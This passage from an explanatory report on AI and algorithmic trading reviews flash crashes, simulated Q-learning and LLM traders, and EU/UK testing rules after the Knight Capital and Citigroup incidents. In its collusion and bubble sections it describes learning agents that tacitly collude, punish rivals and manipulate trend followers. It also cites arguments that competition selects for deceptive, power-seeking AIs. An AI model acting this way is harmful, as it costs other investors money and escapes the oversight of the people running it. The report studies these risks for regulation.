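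Preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) show that the S&P 500 was down about 4.4% at 2:40 and about 8.6% at its low a few minutes later. Bad news can explain some of the first decline, but it does not easily explain why prices fell so much further and then began to recover when trading paused for five seconds, too short for the news from Europe to improve.

In 2015 US prosecutors said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a badly designed selling program was enough to cause it when traders were already nervous.

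The combination of intermediaries that could hold few contracts and a program that sold regardless of price explains most of what happened. Competition most directly affects the intermediaries' capacity. Firms that succeed through speed do not need to keep much capital for holding positions, and a firm that kept extra capital for a crash would earn less than its rivals on ordinary days.

### Do very fast price spikes reveal a machine ecology?

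In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much smaller crashes and spikes that happened too fast for people to react. They counted 18,520 of them in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in check.

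Those of these sudden price moves that lasted less than about a second followed a different statistical pattern from the longer ones. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In their model, algorithms must use simple strategies to act that quickly, and only a limited number of simple strategies exist. Many algorithms therefore end up using the same one, and the price jumps when they all buy or sell together.

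That mechanism is plausible, but the price data cannot show who traded, and a single order can produce the same pattern. Golub, Keane and Poon argued in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) that many of these events came from intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange fills without first checking for better prices elsewhere. A large order of this kind can use up ten price levels in milliseconds.

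Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), used Nasdaq data that identified trades involving high-frequency firms. When one share had an extreme price movement, these firms on average traded against it, which helped limit it. When several shares had extreme movements at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. This is better evidence about fast traders than the shape of price spikes, and it suggests they help with small, isolated shocks more reliably than with large ones.

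### Investors that learn to run

Studies of current AI can examine the mechanism more closely because researchers control what each trader knows. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin on the European Central Bank's website, describes a simulation of investors who must decide whether to redeem (sell back) their shares in a mutual fund. If the economic fundamentals are very weak, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If the fundamentals are strong, it survives even if everybody redeems. In between, each investor does best by making the same choice as the others.

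Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running value for each action in each situation. After each result, it updates that value:

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest result counts. In the experiment, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when fundamentals were strong enough that none of them needed to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

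Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.35 on average. But if α is 0.3, one default reduces the program's estimate for staying from 1.35 to about 0.95, and the program switches to redeeming. It then stops learning about staying unless it occasionally experiments, so the effect of an unlucky result can last much longer than that of a lucky one. These figures are invented, but many programs can learn the same excessive caution this way from separate experiences.

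Investors based on large language models never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were intermediate, identical models with identical instructions made different choices, because the instructions did not specify which outcome the others would expect. Anand and colleagues used another language model to analyse the investors' written reasoning and found that expectations about the other investors drove these choices.

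When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to choose the same action. Anand and colleagues present this convergence as a remedy for unpredictability, but it could be dangerous if the investors all redeem. The Q-learning investors hardly responded to the extra information, because they relied on past payoffs.

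The experiment is much simpler than a real market. Its investors make one kind of decision, and they do not face the human managers, borrowing limits or rival strategies that could start or stop a run. A firm could also train its programs differently, for example by making them experiment more with staying. The finding that Q-learning produces runs depends on these design and training choices. The more general point, that learning from rare losses can make many systems cautious together, applies more easily elsewhere.

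### When adapting to other models raises prices

The "Machine Spirits" experiment by Saxena and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows how instability can arise without a forced sale or a shock. If four of the six LLM agents forecast the asset's true value of 60 and two keep forecasting 120, the price is about 79. An agent earns nothing when its forecast is wrong by more than 7, so the four must raise their forecasts to earn money, which raises the price further.

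The researchers defined a bubble as a price above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods in a row. In mixed markets, bubbles sometimes formed even though only a minority of agents came from models that produce bubbles on their own. Google's Gemini-3-Flash appeared to reason about what the other agents would forecast, and this increased both its earnings and the market's volatility.

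These results challenge the idea that a variety of AI models would be enough to keep markets stable. But every agent in the experiment has a sixth of the influence on the price, however badly it forecasts. In a real market, a trader who bought at five times an asset's value could lose most of its capital and then affect prices less, and others could bet against the bubble by selling short. The experiment leaves out this form of selection, so it is better evidence of how a bubble can start than of how long one would last.

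### Does competition preserve diversity?

Under density dependence, a crowded strategy earns less, which gives firms a reason to differ. The events of 2007 suggest how this protection against crowding can fail. A firm can see its returns falling but not how many others hold the same positions. If it responds with more leverage, its positions grow just when lower returns should be driving capital away. The main losses from crowding also come in rare crises, so a short track record can hide them, just as it can hide the risk of selling insurance against a crash.

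Competition also gives firms little reason to avoid shared suppliers. If one company sells the best data or the cheapest language model, each firm gains by using it, while the risk that everyone makes the same mistake falls on the whole market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each member alone. Their result shows that this kind of loss is possible, but they studied choices such as hiring and did not measure it in trading.

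A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that they tend to act or fail together. How much difference this makes depends on the correlation, ρ, between the systems' results. If n systems each have a volatility of σ, the volatility of their average result is:

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

For 50 systems with a volatility of 10% each, this gives 1.4% if their results are unrelated and 5.6% if the correlation is 0.3. Adding thousands more systems with the same correlation would reduce the 5.6% only to about 5.5%. A market can therefore have many competing firms and still have little protection against a mistake they share.

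The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and amplify shocks, and that widely used models could share weaknesses. It presents these as future risks and says that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

Firms that share a supplier will not necessarily trade alike. Anand and colleagues found that identical language models sometimes disagreed, and two firms can give the same model different data and goals. Conversely, strategies that look different, such as value and trend-following, may both sell because they use the same model and it has misread a headline, or because they borrowed from the same bank and it has demanded its money back.

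Researchers would need records of firms' positions and orders, and of the suppliers and lenders behind each system, to settle the question. If competition preserves diversity, the overlap between firms' positions should shrink soon after the return on a strategy falls, and before a crisis forces anyone to sell. If leverage is hiding the effect, borrowing should rise and the overlap should persist. Correlations on ordinary days are not enough evidence, because systems that usually trade differently may trade alike when prices fall sharply.

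Updates to widely used AI models could provide a test of monoculture. When a supplier updates its model, researchers could compare its customers' orders with those of similar firms that use other models. If the customers' orders became more alike only after the update, the shared model would be a likely cause.

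## Can competition for profit favour collusion or manipulation?

Firms can gain at other investors' expense by agreeing not to compete, for example by promising one another to keep their spreads wide. Their algorithms could also learn to compete less, without any contact between them, because doing so proved profitable. A trader acting alone can mislead or destabilize other investors, as a spoofer does by placing orders it intends to cancel.

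An agreement can be hard to tell from restraint that each trader adopted separately. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The prices did not show how the dealers kept this up, but the US Justice Department later alleged that they had pressured colleagues who broke the convention, sometimes by telephone.

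Algorithms may reach a similar result without any telephone calls to discover. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, define collusion by its results: traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition, and if any of them could temporarily earn even more, at the others' expense, by deviating from the group's behaviour. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that their paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. The objection to the word is reasonable, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

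### How holding back can pay

In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, a new short-lived asset trades in each period. A few speculators know exactly what it will be worth when the period ends. Noise traders place random orders, and a third group, called uninformed investors here, ignores news and buys whenever the price is below the asset's average value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset. With many uninformed investors, the price is approximately:

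price = average value + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders) / 500

Suppose two speculators, A and B, know that the asset is worth $1 more than average. Both want to buy, but every 500 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Without any noise, the model's formulas give these results:

| Behaviour | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | $0.67 | $55.60 | $55.60 |
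| Both hold back | 125 | 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| A breaks ranks | 187.5 | 125 | $0.625 | $70.30 | $46.90 |

When both traders hold back, each earns 12.5% more than under competition, and the price moves only half of the way to the asset's true value instead of two thirds. But each can earn still more by trading more aggressively while the other holds back, so the collusion lasts only if something stops them from doing this.

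### Restraint backed by punishment

A cannot see B's orders, but at the end of the period it can compare the price with the asset's true value. If the price rose by 62.5 cents when restrained trading would have raised it by 50, B probably bought more than its share. Under a price-trigger strategy, a trader holds back until the price moves suspiciously far, then trades competitively for a while. In the example, abandoning restraint earns A an extra $7.80 once, and each period of competition afterwards costs it $6.90. If A values each period's profit 5% less than the previous one's, it takes at least two periods of competition to deter it.

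The threat works only if prices reveal what traders did. A's extra 62.5 shares raise the price by 12.5 cents. The purchase is obvious in Dou and colleagues' quiet market, where random orders typically move the price by 0.02 cents, but hidden in their noisy market, where such orders typically move it by 20 cents. The threat also fails when there are few uninformed investors. The market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders, so even when there is little noise, the speculators keep their orders small enough to hide in it.

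Dou and colleagues proved these limits for rational traders, then replaced the traders with Q-learning programs. Each program chooses among 15 order sizes, based on the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. After each trade it updates its estimate for the order size it used by the Q-learning rule from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.01. The payoff in that rule now includes future profits:

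payoff = profit + 0.95 × best estimated value in the next situation

The programs choose mostly at random at first and gradually stop experimenting. They receive no information about their rivals except through prices and profits. In the quiet market, Dou and colleagues explain what happens as follows:

1. Large orders earn the most against an opponent that chooses at random, so both programs come to favour them.
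2. As random choices become rarer, the programs face each other's large orders. Prices move strongly, profits fall, and the estimated value of large orders falls too.
3. Occasional experiments reveal that after a moderate price move, small orders now pay better. Both programs switch to them, which keeps price moves moderate and leads back to the same situation.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both programs trade aggressively. This has the same effect as a punishment.

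Across 1,000 simulated markets, the two programs captured about 75% of the gap between competitive profits and those of a perfect cartel. Their profits were only about 10% higher than under competition, because the gap is small when there are two traders.

The researchers tested whether punishment was responsible for the extra profit by forcing one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program earned more and its rival earned less, but in the next period both traded aggressively, which left both worse off. When an unexpected random order moved the price slightly, the programs did not react on average. Three larger disturbances of very different sizes all produced a similar reaction, as would happen if any large enough disturbance triggered punishment. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' information, the extra profit disappeared. These results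 are strong evidence that the programs had learned to punish, at least in this market.

### Restraint learned from bad luck

The programs also learned to hold back in the noisy market, where punishment cannot work. Suppose B buys 125 shares and noise traders buy 200. If A buys 187.5 shares, the price rises by slightly more than the asset's extra value, and A loses about $5. If A buys 125 shares instead, it makes $12.50. When noise traders sell 200 shares, A makes $145 with the large order and $112.50 with the small one. The large order earns more on average but does worse when noise traders buy.

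The hot stove effect from the previous section then makes both programs too cautious, since they stop trying large orders after a bad result. Each benefits from the other's caution, so their mistakes raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this effect "artificial stupidity" and the learned punishment "artificial intelligence".

| | Punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arose | Little noise and many uninformed investors | Much noise, or few uninformed investors |
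| Reaction to a rival's larger order | Both trade aggressively, mostly in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise | Weaker collusion | Stronger collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | Stronger collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more speculators | Weaker collusion, from four upwards | Weaker collusion |
| Average profit per speculator | About 54 | About 54 with many uninformed investors, 0.54 with few |

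According to the model's formulas, each speculator would have earned about 49 under competition in the markets with many uninformed investors. In the quiet market, the speculators' profits came almost entirely from the uninformed investors, who lost about 108 in total. In the noisy market, the uninformed investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

### Would it happen in a live market?

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during US trading hours, that would take from three years to more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But each firm would then choose its own simulated opponents, and a program that has learned to punish price moves in one simulator may misread the price moves of a rival trained in another.

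Language models could make long training unnecessary. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM agents pricing ordinary goods quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. That makes training time a weaker objection, though pricing goods is simpler than trading on private information.

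Q-learning is also very simple. Greater sophistication would probably not remove the learned punishment, because giving the programs more information about past prices and orders strengthened it. Biased learning is more vulnerable to greater sophistication. In the noisy example, an engineer who tried both order sizes about 130 times each could expect a t-statistic of 2 in favour of the larger one. A firm that ran this test would switch to the larger size. Dou and colleagues reply that the bias comes from reinforcement learning's general tendency to avoid actions that have gone badly, but firms could still check for it.

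Most of the experiments have only two speculators. When there were many speculators, the programs captured a smaller share of the possible gain from collusion, but that gain is much larger. With nine speculators, a perfect cartel would earn 2.8 times the competitive profit, so capturing even a tenth of the difference would raise profits by 18%. Small numbers of competitors are also realistic in some activities, such as the London speed races, which six firms dominated.

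### Does selection break collusion or spread it?

Farmer's invasion test suggests that collusion attracts competitors. If A and B collude, a newcomer with very little capital makes 50 cents on each share it buys, compared with 33 cents if they compete. A newcomer with more capital would earn the most by buying 125 shares. If A and B did not react, all three would then earn $31.25 each, the same as three competing traders would earn, so one independent rival would eliminate the gain from collusion.

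A and B might instead treat the unusual price rise as a reason to punish. If both raised their orders to 167 shares, the newcomer's best order would be 83 shares, which would earn $13.90. Punishment could therefore keep out a rival with running costs of $20 a period, even though it would have made money if A and B had kept holding back. The newcomer would also need to know the asset's value as well as A and B do, which may be the greater obstacle.

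Dou and colleagues vary the number of speculators between simulations, but no speculator enters partway through one. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing entry in a simulated market for ordinary goods. When they let one Q-learning seller enter and leave at random, profits fell but stayed above the competitive level. That seller was another learning program that could join in the collusion, so a rival designed to undercut the group would be a harder test.

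Once firms can replace their programs, whether restraint spreads depends on how they judge success. Suppose A stops holding back while B still does, and both traders then compete for two periods. Over the three periods, A earns $181.50 and B earns $158.10. If firms copy whichever program beat its direct rival, they will copy A's, and restraint will disappear. But two traders who hold back in another market earn $187.50 each, so firms that compare profits across markets will copy their programs, and restraint will spread.

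Restraint that comes from biased learning is easier to break, because the rival does not retaliate. A keeps earning $70.30 a period as long as B does not adapt. Such restraint is likely to last only if nobody tries larger orders, for example because all the firms bought the same learning program from one supplier.

Some field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing algorithms. They inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices. This suggests that collusive behaviour can spread through ordinary software purchases. However, petrol stations face a few visible local rivals and new stations take years to build, whereas a new trading program can enter a market in a day.

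### Bubbles made for trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators that plan ahead in a market with trend followers and with arbitrageurs whose limited resources prevent them from correcting every mispricing. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs with a planning component. They learn to start a bubble by buying together, then sell to the trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. According to Goldstein (2026), this coordinated selling produces a reversal like a crash. The programs can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low before buying.

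Suppose two speculators each buy 100 shares at an average of $101 when the asset is worth $100, and trend followers then raise the price to $106. If the speculators sell together, their orders push the price down and they receive an average of $103 per share, a profit of $200 each. If one sells first, it might receive $105 per share and make $400, while the other receives $101 and makes no profit.

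Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell early. Punishment is also difficult, because when no large bubble forms, the others have little means of penalizing whoever sold early. Dou reports that the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers, and that they settled on destabilizing strategies when trend following was strong.

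The speculators' strategy is closer to manipulation than the restraint in the earlier experiments, because they profit by moving the price away from the asset's value. It also goes further than the behaviour of the LLM forecasters in the last section, whose bubbles arose as they adapted to one another's expectations. But the strategy needs trend followers to keep buying, so how long it could last in a live market would depend on how quickly new money replaced their losses.

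### Traders that profit from instability

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, takes the argument about manipulation further in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He imagines two trading agents based on deep neural networks. Val estimates what assets are worth, and Flo predicts what other traders will do. A sudden change in supply and demand harms Val, but Flo can profit from it. Hall suggests that Flo might therefore learn to make such shocks larger, and that nobody might notice this tendency until a crisis.

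In the previous section, a leveraged fund had to sell shares after a loss. A program that predicted those sales could sell the same shares short in advance, which would deepen the fund's losses and force it to sell more. The program could then buy the shares back from the fund at a lower price. It could learn to do this without any concept of harm, if selling into a falling market had earned it high rewards.

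Hall presents this as a thought experiment about future systems. He notes that a Dutch regulator found that trading firms mainly used simple statistical models instead of neural networks. A program trained only on past data cannot learn to amplify shocks, because recorded prices do not respond to its orders. It would have to learn in live markets, where crises are rare, or in a simulator where other traders react to its orders. Dou's planning programs show that a program can learn destabilizing behaviour in such a simulator, which makes Hall's idea more plausible than it was in 2024.

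Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This still seems to be mostly a future concern, since few firms in the Bank's survey, published about two weeks earlier, expected to let AI agents execute trades.

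### Does competition select for harmful traits?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competing companies and armed forces will hand more work to whichever AI systems get the best results. He expects this to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and put their own spread ahead of human interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among the main sources of risk when many AI agents interact, and warns that competition can produce harmful dispositions no designer wanted.

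Trading provides good evidence that firms that select strategies by measured profit will keep ones that cost other people money, such as sniping stale quotes or buying ahead of someone else's order on a blockchain. They may also keep strategies whose risks are hidden from their own managers. But the same pressure rewards market makers for quoting narrower spreads, so competition does not consistently favour harmful behaviour. The result depends on whether a strategy earns its profit by providing something useful, and on what its owners measure.

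The collusion experiments give limited support to Hendrycks's argument because their programs changed by learning from rewards, and no investor or firm chose among them. Selection between firms could preserve or eliminate what the programs learned, as the example with A and B shows. The trading studies also provide no evidence that selection favours systems that resist human control. A firm can shut down a profitable program whenever it likes, and the programs in these experiments had no way to prevent that and no reward for trying.

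### Intent and liability

In the United States, the main law against collusion, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. Dou and colleagues point out that enforcers therefore look for communication or shared intent, and there is neither when programs separately learn to keep their orders small. A remedy would also be awkward, because placing small orders is normally legal and a court would have to order firms to trade more aggressively.

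Manipulation laws that depend on intent are also hard to apply to programs that learn. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. A program that learns that placing and cancelling large orders raises its reward may do exactly what a human spoofer does, although nobody planned it. Market abuse rules in the UK and the European Union partly avoid this problem because they also cover orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. These rules still fit poorly when programs learn to hold back from some trades, because the orders the programs do place are genuine and the harm comes from the trades they do not make.

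Manipulation is harder to prove in bubbles aimed at trend followers. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the speculators behind these bubbles as manipulating trend followers, but all their orders could be real purchases or sales. A regulator would have to show that the speculators traded to mislead others rather than because they expected the price to rise.

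Hall argues that managers who choose a complex model over a simpler one are responsible for any harm that results from the difference, and cannot excuse themselves by saying that the model behaved unlike their simplified explanation of it. Their responsibility is clearest once the firm discovers that a program profits by misleading other traders. Even if nobody intended the program to learn this, keeping it running is then a human decision. But unless the law also punishes failure to investigate, the rule gives firms a reason not to examine their profits, since a prosecutor could then prove less about what they knew.

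## Can testing rules keep up with algorithms that change?

Courts can punish a firm only after its algorithm has done harm. Regulators try to prevent the harm by making firms test their algorithms before using them and again after important changes. These rules suit a program that stays the same between tests, but they are harder to apply to a model that is retrained every week or keeps learning while it trades.

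### The European rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, covers algorithmic trading. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6.

The rules apply whenever a program determines any feature of an order other than where to send it. According to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, a firm can't avoid them by having a person approve each order (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). The program has still chosen the price, size or timing. A program that only suggests investments to a trader falls outside the rules, provided no algorithm then carries out the trade.

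Under these rules, the firm that owns the market maker Kestrel would have to do the following:

1. Before deployment, it checks that Kestrel works correctly with the exchange's systems. It also tests in a separate environment whether Kestrel behaves as intended, including in a stressed market.
2. It introduces Kestrel to live trading gradually, within limits set in advance.
3. It passes every order through pre-trade controls. These cap the order's price, value and volume, the number of messages Kestrel can send, and the number of times it can repeat a trade automatically.
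4. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor Kestrel in real time. The firm must also have a kill function, which cancels its unexecuted orders at once.
5. After any material change, meaning a modification that may alter Kestrel's behaviour, risk or compliance, the firm tests it again.
6. Once a year, the firm assesses its compliance with each article of RTS 6 and validates its algorithms and controls. The risk team leads this work, and senior managers approve the result.

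The firm must also stress test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months. If they handled 4 million messages on the busiest day, they must cope with 8 million. This tests whether the computers can handle the load, but not whether Kestrel makes sensible decisions. The test becomes easier after a calm six months, which is when a firm may be least prepared for a crisis.

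A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to understand how the algorithm works and be able to shut it down without the supplier's consent.

### What counts as a change?

ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 because national supervisors were applying the rules differently. One problem was that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 explains what makes one strategy distinct from another. Suppose a system trades 300 different stocks on four exchanges. Its owner could report a single strategy and test it once, or report 1,200, one for each stock on each exchange, and leave supervisors unable to tell which ones matter.

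ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective. The strategy must produce observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from others. By this definition, Kestrel looks like one strategy. But ESMA adds that an objective may be specific to certain market conditions, instruments or venues, so a firm could still argue that Kestrel is several strategies.

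The definition of a material change is also broad, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes. It covers "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, new markets, different risk limits, a replacement data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must approve every material change and record it with the time it was made.

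Retraining a model almost always changes its behaviour at least slightly. Read literally, the definition would therefore require a new test after each retraining, or about 250 tests a year for a model retrained after every trading day. But ESMA says only that it would be good practice to consider retesting after the changes it gives as examples. Firms can therefore decide that each retraining is too small a change to matter.

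ESMA warns firms that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. However, it doesn't say how to measure the cumulative change or how large it can become before a firm must act.

The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, but MiFID II and RTS 6 remain law. The EU's AI Act adds little. Its strictest duties apply to uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, which don't currently include algorithmic trading, though the list is subject to annual review. A trading system that interacts directly with the public may have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

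### How small changes add up

Suppose Kestrel's typical order is 400 shares. Its owner retrains it on 250 nights in a year, and each retraining changes the typical order size by 0.5%. The firm tests Kestrel again only if a single retraining changes the size by more than 5%, so none of the 250 retrainings triggers a test.

If each change is equally likely to be up or down, most of them cancel out. The typical shift after 250 nights is 0.5% × √250, or about 8%, which leaves the order size at around 370 or 430 shares. If every change is upward, the order size grows by a factor of 1.005²⁵⁰, or about 3.5. Kestrel then typically orders about 1,390 shares, an increase of roughly 250%, without any new test.

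Changes in the same direction are a realistic worry because retraining favours whatever has recently made money. If larger orders keep earning more, each night's data will push the order size up again. The table compares the firm's original rule with three remedies:

| Rule | If changes are random | If every change is upward |
|---|---|---|
| Test after a single change above 5% | No tests | No tests |
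| Test when the size is more than 5% from the last tested version | About two tests a year | 25 tests a year |
| Raise an alarm when the size is more than 25% from January's version | About a 1 in 200 chance of an alarm | Alarm on night 45 |
| Block any order above 1,000 shares | Almost never affects a typical order | Blocks typical orders from night 184 |

The cumulative threshold in the second row would catch the drift early, but the comparison restarts after each test. If Kestrel passes all 25 tests, its order size still more than triples, and the people approving each step may see only a 5% change.

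A fixed reference version, as in the third row, shows the total drift and gives the firm a model to return to if the new one fails. But if the market has changed since January, the firm may want a model that differs greatly from January's version, so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic return to the old model.

The hard limit in the last row applies to a large order whatever its cause, including an error in the firm's own tests. But it has no effect for the first 183 nights, while Kestrel's typical order grows to two and a half times its original size. Kestrel can also send more orders without breaking a limit on the size of each one, so the firm also needs limits on total position and rate of trading.

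These remedies work best together, but each depends on measuring the right behaviour. Kestrel's typical order could stay at 400 shares all year while its orders in a falling market triple in size. To detect this, the firm could run every new version through the same recorded situations, including past crises, and compare its orders with those of the reference version.

Small changes inside a model can also have sudden effects. If a Q-learning program's estimates for two actions are almost equal, a tiny update can make it switch from small orders to large ones. A firm should therefore measure changes in a program's orders, not just in its internal numbers.

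Even an algorithm that never changes may need many tests if its decisions are partly random, as an LLM agent's often are. If an agent places a dangerous order in one of every 1,000 runs of the same scenario, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. The firm would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes the cause in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

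The old code, called Power Peg, divided customers' orders into smaller ones. A counter stopped the code once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server, and Knight did not require a colleague to check. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

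The server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because they were not designed as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop new orders. At that morning's average rate, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

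Power Peg's trading logic had hardly changed since 2003. It became dangerous because the system around it changed, so a rule that requires tests only when a firm alters a strategy could have missed the problem. ESMA's wider definition includes changes to trading systems and would probably have covered both the counter's move in 2005 and the 2012 deployment.

Knight's history also shows how little an annual review can achieve. Its chief executive signed the yearly certificate on risk controls in March 2012, less than five months before the accident. The reviews behind it mainly listed Knight's existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

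### The Nordic flash crash

The errors at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022 began with a person. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows it through the bank's systems:

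| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Remaining after the order-entry system's hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Still able to trade after further suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Traders cannot override a hard block, which stops an order, but they can override a soft block, which only gives a warning. The trader saw 711 warnings in one window, with 18 visible without scrolling, and overrode all the soft ones with one click. The field the trader used to check the basket's value showed minus 58 million because a data feed had failed and the system had replaced the missing price with −1.

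The algorithm worked as the bank expected. It divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day, which is one reason only 0.3% of the basket was sold in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled it. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall, but their size and timing make them a likely cause of much of it. The bank lost $48 million.

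The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard block on the value of each order in a basket, but it was set at $2 billion, 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell.

The bank had also weakened a control that suspended orders in a share once its price had moved by a certain percentage. It raised this threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it for more than two years, although markets had long since calmed. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. A firm can therefore increase its risk by loosening the limits around an algorithm, even if the algorithm itself does not change.

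Monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team did not receive most of its alerts because its software filtered them out. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds that Citigroup tested each system separately but did not test how an order moved through all of them, so each system could pass its own test even though the whole chain was unsafe. The PRA had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

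After the crash, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU, and the 2026 briefing reflects what they found. It tells firms to apply limits to both the original order and the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into, to prevent traders from overriding hard blocks, and to review the limits regularly. It also strongly recommends soft blocks that a trader can dismiss only by re-entering or revising the order.

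### The British and American approaches

The UK applies its own version of RTS 6, so its firms face the same basic cycle of tests, limits and annual assessments. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that their self-assessments had improved since the regulator's previous review in 2018 and that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls.

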